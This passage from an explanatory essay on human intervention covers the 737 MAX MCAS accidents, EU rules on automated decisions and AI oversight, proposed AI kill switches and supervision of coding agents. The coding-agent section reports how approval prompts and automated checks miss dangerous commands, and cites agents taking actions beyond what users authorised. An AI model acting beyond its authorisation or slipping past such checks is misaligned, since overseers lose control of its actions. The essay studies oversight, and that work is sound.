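| Speed, in knots | Turns needed to balance the aircraft | Result |
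|---|---|---|
| 220 | 64.5 | The wheel barely moved, and the pilots could not complete one turn |
| 250 | 55.5 | The wheel did not move |
| 300 | 42 | The wheel did not move |

When one pilot could not move the wheel, both tried together. Higher speed reduced the number of turns needed but made each turn harder.

The investigators also used a test rig at Boeing in Seattle. At 340 knots, with the stabiliser 1.5 units out of position, nobody could turn the wheel with one hand, and turning it with two was awkward and took 30 to 40 pounds of force. The rig could not reproduce the accident's error of about 2.5 units, which would have required more force.

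Neither test matched the flight exactly, because the simulator tests stopped at 300 knots and the rig could not go beyond 1.5 units. But the investigators found the wheel harder to turn on the rig than in the simulator at 340 knots, so the simulator probably did not exaggerate the difficulty. Even if the first officer had been able to turn the wheel, he would have needed about 40 turns, which would have taken 80 seconds at one turn every two seconds. Meanwhile, the captain was asking him to help pull the column, which the crew were pulling with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kg).

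Boeing had assumed that pilots could counter the failure without exceptional strength. That may have been true of a small error at moderate speed, but the force required grew with every second of delay and every incomplete correction. Testing whether pilots recognise a failure therefore also requires testing whether they can still move the controls by then.

With the wheel stuck, turning the motor back on was an understandable way to regain control, although it went against the FAA's instruction, which depended on the crew being able to trim by hand. Electric trim could still have raised the nose if the captain had held the switch, but his inputs were brief and the stabiliser stayed at about 2.3 units. The recorders do not show why he trimmed so little. The crew also tried to engage the autopilot again. About five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS acted for the last time.

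### The dispute over the crews' part

The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the only probable cause was MCAS repeatedly commanding the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The BEA agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew's actions also contributed, particularly before MCAS first acted. The crew should have responded to the stall warning by disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot reduced power. They also trimmed too little and barely discussed what was wrong. The BEA thought the first officer, who had 361 total flying hours, was probably overwhelmed.

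The NTSB also wanted the investigators to list the crew's handling of the emergency as a cause. When the investigators left its comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former NTSB member John Lauber argued that leaving out other factors meant missing important safety lessons.

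The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The BEA thought the only possible explanation was an impact, most likely with a bird. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft that a bird could not have caused. There was less disagreement about Lion Air 610. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019) reports that they included poor crew coordination and maintenance as well as the design.

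The BEA is right that the Ethiopian crew missed several steps and that investigators should have asked why, but those omissions do not excuse the design. Boeing's safety rating depended on pilots responding correctly, so the company needed to know how often ordinary crews would do so under these conditions. This rate is h in the designer's formula from the first section, the share of errors that people catch, and Boeing had treated it as close to 100%.

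Three crews faced the failure, and one landed safely. If 99% of crews could have coped, and each crew's outcome was independent, the chance of at least two out of three failing would have been about 1 in 3,400. At 90%, it would have been about 1 in 36. Three flights are too few to estimate h, but they are strong evidence against treating a correct response as nearly certain. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without assessing the individual pilots, finding that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

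### What the redesign changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA set up an independent team to evaluate the new MCAS and let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) presents the team's work. European approval followed in January 2021, the same month as EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

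Boeing made three main changes to the software:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. A single broken sensor no longer starts it, so pilots do not have to stop it.
- MCAS activates only once in response to a false high reading. If both sensors fail in the same way, pilots have one movement to correct instead of a series.
- MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. This makes intervention physically easier, even for a crew that has not worked out what is wrong.

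The first two changes mainly reduce the need for intervention. The third also makes it less important how quickly the crew reacts, because a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond still has enough control to keep the aircraft level.

Other changes help pilots recognise and handle a failure. The warning that the sensors disagree now works on every MAX. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again, whereas the Ethiopian captain's conversion training from the earlier 737 had been computer-based. The revised runaway checklist tells pilots to control their speed and reduce the force on the control column with electric trim before they use the cut-out switches. It also says that slowing down makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn and that both pilots may turn it together. These steps address what went wrong on Ethiopian 302, but they still depend on pilots remembering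 and applying them under pressure.

A broken sensor can still set off the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed warnings. European regulators allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. This removes a distraction, but only after the pilots have correctly decided that the warning is false.

### Changes to certification

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. When manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, the NTSB wanted them to consider every alert that could accompany that failure. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, write those methods into its certification rules, and require systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear together.

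The US Congress adopted part of the last idea in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise their actions. Shortly before the deadline, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add further safety features to the MAX, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

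In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rules for system safety assessments. A main aim was to address latent failures, which stay hidden until another failure makes them dangerous. Controlling these failures better means pilots have to intervene less often, but a manufacturer that still relies on pilots to respond needs evidence that ordinary crews can do so in time.

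## Laws that require a person to be able to step in

Boeing chose to rely on pilots to stop MCAS, whereas two European Union laws require organisations to allow human intervention in some automated processes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people affected by automated decisions, such as someone whose loan application a computer has rejected. The AI Act is meant to equip the people who operate certain AI systems to intervene, such as the bank employee who sees the computer's decision. The employee has access to the controls but may not notice that anything is wrong, while the applicant, who has more reason to object, has no access.

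### A right for the person affected

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains, as it explained in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). An organisation may make such a decision only in three situations:

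- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the same rights.

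Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the affected person asks for human intervention, and somebody at the organisation then reviews the decision and may override it. The organisation normally has a month to respond, whereas pulling Toyota's cord brings a second person within a minute. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so a person refused a mortgage may lose the house they wanted to buy before anybody reviews the case.

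An organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, according to guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Four Uber drivers relied on this distinction in court after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Having reviewers was not enough, because Uber had neither heard the drivers' side nor shown that the reviewers had the information and authority to change the outcome.

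### When a credit score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

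The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a company that grants no loans can make an automated decision about one. It was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
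2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by evaluating personal characteristics, and nobody disputed that this met the GDPR's definition of profiling.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

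All three conditions were met, so the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A person at the bank may still sign the refusal, but by then the score has largely determined the outcome.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

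It remains uncertain how strongly a lender must draw on a score before producing that score counts as a prohibited decision, because the CJEU set no percentage. If a bank refused 98 of every 100 applicants who scored below a certain level, the judgment would clearly cover its practice. If another bank asked applicants with the same low score for payslips and refused 60 of every 100, the judgment's application would be open to argument. A scoring company may therefore make a prohibited decision about one applicant and only supply information about another, depending on how its customers use the score.

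Credit scoring remains lawful under the ruling if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided one. That court already had serious doubts, because the German rule covered the use of scores but not their creation.

### What the person must be able to find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the CJEU what the company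 should tell her.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm would not be enough, because it would not be concise or intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

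Suppose the company tells her she would have passed if she had not moved house twice in the past year. If she has lived at the same address for ten years, she now knows that her file contains someone else's addresses and can ask the company to correct it. If she did move twice, she can argue that moving has little bearing on whether she will pay €10 a month. However, such an explanation covers only the change the company chooses to describe, so it may leave out another factor that she could have disputed more easily.

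A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, refuse access when a trade secret is at stake.

### Intervenability as a goal of data protection

An organisation can honour these rights only if its systems let it change what happens to one person's data. Martin Rost and Kirsten Bock, two German data-protection specialists, made this a design goal in *Privacy by Design und die Neuen Schutzziele* ("privacy by design and the new protection goals", 2011). They added three goals to the existing computer-security goals of keeping data confidential, intact and available. Transparency means that people can find out what happens to their data. Unlinkability means that an organisation cannot combine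 data collected for separate purposes. Intervenability means that the people concerned can effectively exercise rights such as correction, deletion and objection.

They paired intervenability with integrity, the goal of keeping data intact, because the two goals conflict. A credit agency has good reason to stop people from altering its records, since a borrower could otherwise erase a real debt. But a person whose file contains a stranger's debt needs the agency to change the file. The agency can serve both goals by letting an authorised employee correct the entry, recording who changed what, and sending the correction to every lender that received the old version.

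Herrmann wants the effect of an intervention to expire, but the stranger's debt should stay deleted. If the debt reappears in the next monthly delivery of data, the person has to start again. A request under Article 22 can therefore require someone to override one refusal and make a lasting correction to the data behind it.

### Equipping the operator

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some qualify because of their use, for instance in assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Others are part of products that already have to meet safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which presents the current text of the law, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Those assigned to do so must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

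- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

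The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name to it, and the deployer, the customer that uses it. The provider has to build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures that the deployer can put in place, or both. The deployer has to choose the people who will oversee the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

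This division makes sense because a bank decides how much time its staff get but cannot easily add a control that the software lacks. But both companies may appear to do their part and still leave a gap. For example, the provider could supply an "override" button and instructions to check doubtful cases, while the bank expects each employee to handle 200 cases a day. The bank is responsible for whether its staff have the necessary support, although that may depend on how long the provider's screens take to read.

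Article 14 covers rejecting an output and stopping the system, but little in between. Herrmann proposes ways to change a rule for a week, to try out a change safely and to have the system return to normal by itself. Article 14 does not require any of these, although its general duty to let people "intervene in the operation" is broad enough to include them. A provider that offers only an override and a stop button could still argue that it has complied.

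A safe state also differs between systems. If a bank halts its credit-scoring software, applications wait and an employee can deal with the urgent ones. But cutting power to a machine that is holding a heavy load may make it drop the load. The designer has to work out in advance what should keep running after someone presses the stop button.

#### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the AI Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Either person can therefore prevent the deployer from acting on the match, whereas Herrmann and colleagues' two-person rule for starting an intervention favours letting the automated process continue.

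In a hypothetical case, a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 100 are right, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones. With one reviewer, the organisation acts on 90 right matches and 90 wrong ones. With two reviewers who judge independently and must both confirm a match, it acts on 81 right matches and nine wrong ones. It misses nine more right matches, but 81 fewer people suffer because of a mistake. The law requires the two reviewers to check separately, which helps keep their judgements independent.

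The two-person rule does not have to apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People in these settings may have the most to lose from a false match.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, or *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July and left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

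| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rights under Article 22 of the GDPR | In force, with the same wording as before |
| Supporting staff in learning about AI | In force, in a weaker form since July |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Every organisation that provides or uses AI systems must support its staff, but it no longer has to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge. A refused loan applicant can currently ask for human intervention under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not yet require the bank to have someone competent intervene, or the software company to supply a control for overriding the score.

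Many systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without the controls that Article 14 requires. This gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, possibly including ones that would make intervention easier. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

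The EU also exempted AI in machinery from direct application of Article 14. The Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the separate machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

#### The proposal to change Article 22

The amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22, but a separate proposal in the Digital Omnibus package would. Under the present rules, a court deciding whether an automated decision was necessary for a contract can consider whether a person could have made it just as well. According to Turki, under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary.

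Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to past disputes. They conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case against the drivers it deactivated, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. If the safeguards in Article 22 stay as they are, though, Uber would still have to offer the drivers human intervention on request. The change would mainly affect whether a person must be involved before drivers lose their income or only after they complain.

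Another proposed change could make complaining harder by letting employers refuse a request for personal data if the worker wants it for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola used such requests to learn how the companies' systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose information about certain automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec argue that the change would make similar cases harder. A trade union body commissioned their study, which predicts how courts would apply a text that may still change. But the underlying problem is real, because the company holds most of the evidence a driver needs.

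The change to Article 22 may not survive the negotiations. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the proposed restructuring of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March by the digital-rights network EDRi. The member states settled their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come. The European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

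### Ben Green's objection

Both laws assume that a person who reviews an automated decision will improve it. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found three main approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machine, requiring that officials keep their discretion, and requiring that human involvement be meaningful. He then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

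The research gave Green little reason for confidence. People often follow wrong recommendations, and when they override a recommendation, they often make the result worse. In experiments Green had run with Yiling Chen, participants used a risk score to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy, and generally did worse than the score alone.

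Green's larger worry is that the rules do harm when reviewers fail to help. A government agency can introduce a flawed algorithm and answer critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm harms someone, the blame falls on that official instead of on the agency's leaders or the company that sold the software. Article 14's requirement that people remain aware of automation bias is open to the same objection, because warning people about the bias may do more to make them responsible for missed errors than to prevent those errors.

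He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify why the decision is suitable for one and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This resembles the NTSB's call for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots.

### How much reviewers change

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

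A low override rate is grounds for suspicion, but a company that reports only this rate has not shown how well its reviewers catch errors. Suppose that software makes 10,000 refusals and 200 of them are wrong. One reviewer reverses 100 refusals, all of them wrong. Another reverses 100 chosen at random, of which about two were wrong. Both changed 1% of the decisions, but the first caught half the errors and the second caught about 1%.

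Green's critics can reply that most of these failures come from badly arranged reviews. The Polish counsellors and the Shanghai pharmacists were short of time. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had the records and authority to correct some of the software's mistakes. The court in the Uber case also looked for information and authority.

The evidence supports this reply only in part. Time, authority and information make a useful review possible, but the car-parts buyers in the retail experiments had all three and still lost money on most of their overrides. Good review also costs money, and an organisation that automates to cut staff costs has reason to spend little on it. Green's demand for evidence beforehand is therefore consistent with thinking that good review can work. He and his critics disagree more about whether organisations will provide it if nobody demands that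 evidence.

An organisation could collect this evidence at modest cost by mixing cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. With about 100 such cases, it could estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points, at 95% confidence. It would have to ensure that the planted errors harmed no one and that reviewers could not recognise the test cases. It would also need to include cases the software got right, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch all the errors without telling good decisions from bad ones.

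### Legally required kill switches

In 2026, politicians and AI developers discussed a more drastic power, shutting down an entire AI system. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported in mid-September that members of both parties supported the bill and that it was still in committee. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had just suggested making kill switches mandatory. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month.

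A kill switch is an emergency stop on a very large scale. A bank employee who overrides a credit score changes the outcome for one applicant, and the software keeps running. If a developer shuts down the model behind that software, every bank, hospital or other business that relies on the model loses it at once, until someone restarts it. The stop button in Article 14 falls between the two because it halts one system in one organisation. The American bill is broader than its name suggests, because it also covers throttling or suspending a model, which could be temporary and leave much of the service intact.

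Stopping a model can be simple if its developer controls the computers it runs on. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that someone could cut the power or unplug a cable. But he considers stopping AI worldwide almost impossible. Defenders have to know where a system is running before they can isolate it. A switch at the developer's data centre would not stop copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

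Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described a design in which each data-centre chip needs a message from the authorities every minute and stops if none arrives. In an emergency, the authorities could stop the chips without having to reach them, by no longer sending messages, but a fault in the messaging would also stop them. A year has about 525,600 minutes, so if one message in a million failed to arrive, a chip would stop needlessly about once every two years. If all the chips depended on the same transmitter, a fault in it would stop them all together. Allowing several missed messages before a chip stops would prevent most needless stops, but it would also delay a real emergency stop.

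#### Who would decide to use it

Nitzberg pointed out that people would have to decide when to use the switch, perhaps before they had all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argued that companies need to set policies for this in advance, and that a kill switch should be a range of measures for stopping, isolating or safely degrading a system. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers the image of a single switch misleading, because so many technologies are connected.

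If the developer decides when to use the switch, it has an incentive not to, because, as Vermeer noted, a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose that an unnecessary shutdown costs 1 unit, all borne by the developer, and that a justified one prevents 99 units of harm. Under the threshold C/(C + L) from the first section, stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance of serious harm exceeds 1%. But if only 4 of those 99 units would fall on the developer, stopping is worthwhile for the developer only above 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the developer would keep the model running even though stopping it would be better for society.

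A government agency would not lose sales, but it would know less about the model and might act too late or for political reasons. It might also underestimate the harm to people who depend on the service. A law could let either the developer or the agency order a short suspension, and require a fuller review before anyone extends it or restarts the model. That would keep the first decision quick and reversible, although even a short suspension could be dangerous for a hospital with no other way to do the work.

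## AI coding agents: approving each step or interrupting

A coding agent is an AI program that carries out software tasks described in ordinary language. A language model reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands, checks the results and decides what to do next, until it has finished or needs help. The user usually wants to correct one task and let the agent carry on, whereas a kill switch would cut off everyone who relies on the model.

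Suppose a developer at a theatre asks an agent to make the booking program show prices with tax included. The agent reads 30 files, edits eight and tests the program. It may also decide to change how the customer database stores prices, which the developer did not ask for. She could prevent this at three intervention points:

- Approving a plan: the agent reads the project and describes what it intends to do before it changes anything. If the plan mentions the database, she can tell the agent to leave it alone.
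- Approving each action: before the agent edits a file or runs a command, it displays an approval prompt, a request that a person permit an action before the system takes it. She can refuse the command that alters the database.
- Interrupting a run: the agent works without asking, and she stops or redirects it if she sees that it is about to change the database.

Approving an agent's plan takes one decision about a page of text, while approving each action can take dozens of decisions, often with little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but starts a setup script, so approving it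 permits whatever the script contains. Relying on interruption instead takes no effort while the agent is doing well, but someone has to be watching when it goes wrong.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

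Both figures can rise because refusing a prompt and interrupting a run are alternative ways to correct the same mistake. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, while a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt the run. Only the second response counts as an interruption in the data.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the work, but mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users saw prompts unless they changed the settings. People who disliked the agent may have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group different from the start. The averages also do not show whether the people who turned off the prompts were the ones who interrupted.

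People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions had little to do with danger, so the increase is better evidence that people steer the work than that they would catch a harmful command in time.

Short turns are also easier to watch than long ones. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By Bainbridge's estimate, even a motivated person could not keep watching for that long if little happened.

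*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many probably supervise some tasks more closely than others. About 70% paid more attention when the work was important or risky. One interviewee described skipping the review when a deadline was three hours away.

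### One dangerous command among routine prompts

People who have approved many harmless prompts may start approving them without reading. This is habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 agent users clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read them carefully. Clicking "Always Allow" reconfigures the agent to allow later actions too, often without the user having considered what those might be.

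Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with overrides of drug alerts, the rate alone does not show whether the decisions were right, since most commands are harmless. To find out how often people catch a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

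Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

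If testers had reviewed every command in addition to the automated check, they would have caught only six more dangerous ones. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is a likely cause, although the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

#### How far the result applies to real work

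The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. Developers might be more careful with their own customers' data. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the results in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so it had an interest in results that favored the check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on that article, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation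 of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks.

The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look like reasonable steps towards what the user wants. For instance, an agent asked to tidy up old versions of a program might delete copies that colleagues use, which the request did not necessarily permit. In an earlier test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

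Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to either method, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These percentages of flagged sessions also do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

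People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were too few harmless actions for participants to get used to approving everything. Participants may also have approved some of the seven deliberately. Only 12% refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

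### What an approval prompt is worth

In the designer's example in the first section, an intervention point was worth about 3 per case because people caught 60% of errors. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, and the other figures stayed the same, the value would be

0.01 × 0.136 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1.36 − 1.98 − 1 = −1.62

The prompt would then cost more than it saved.

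The other figures are invented, so this does not show that approval prompts are worthless in general. People who click through prompts also refuse few sound actions. If f fell in proportion to h, from 2% to about 0.45%, the value would be close to zero. If an error cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the prompt would be worth about 11 per case even at the testers' low catch rate.

Removing harmless prompts can make the remaining ones worthwhile. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where its actions cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut the number of prompts by 84%. Suppose that 100 prompts contain one error and that the 84 removed were all harmless. The error is now among 16 prompts, so q rises from 1% to 6.25%. If people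 still catch 13.6% of errors, each remaining prompt is worth

0.0625 × 0.136 × 1,000 − 0.9375 × 0.02 × 100 − 1 ≈ 5.6

People catch no more errors than before, but they no longer spend time on 84 prompts that involved no errors. This works only if the sandbox contains the agent.

Yan's experiment suggests that people do not judge prompts better just because they get fewer of them. In one group, an automated review approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than participants who reviewed all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. They could have banned a whole category, but for 114 of 140 rules they told the assistant to ask. When it asked about actions that went beyond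 the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may well be more attentive to plans, because plans are easier to understand and appear less often. But even if people were equally attentive to both, they could reject plans more often because plans need changing more often.

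A plan is a draft, and sending it back is a normal way to improve it. Developers also tend to ask for plans when a task is difficult. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for its coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for obvious corrections. Suppose 45% of plans and 3.5% of actions need changing. If people notice 85% of the problems in each and never reject anything sound, they will reject about 38% of plans and 3% of actions, almost exactly the gap Anthropic observed.

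A better test would put the same mistake in a plan for one group of developers and in an action prompt for another, then compare how many notice it. Even if both groups noticed it equally often, the plan would have the advantage of coming before there is anything to undo. But a plan can cover only the actions foreseen when it is written. In the theatre example, a failed test might lead the agent to change the database after the developer has approved a plan that did not mention it.

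### What a clean interruption requires

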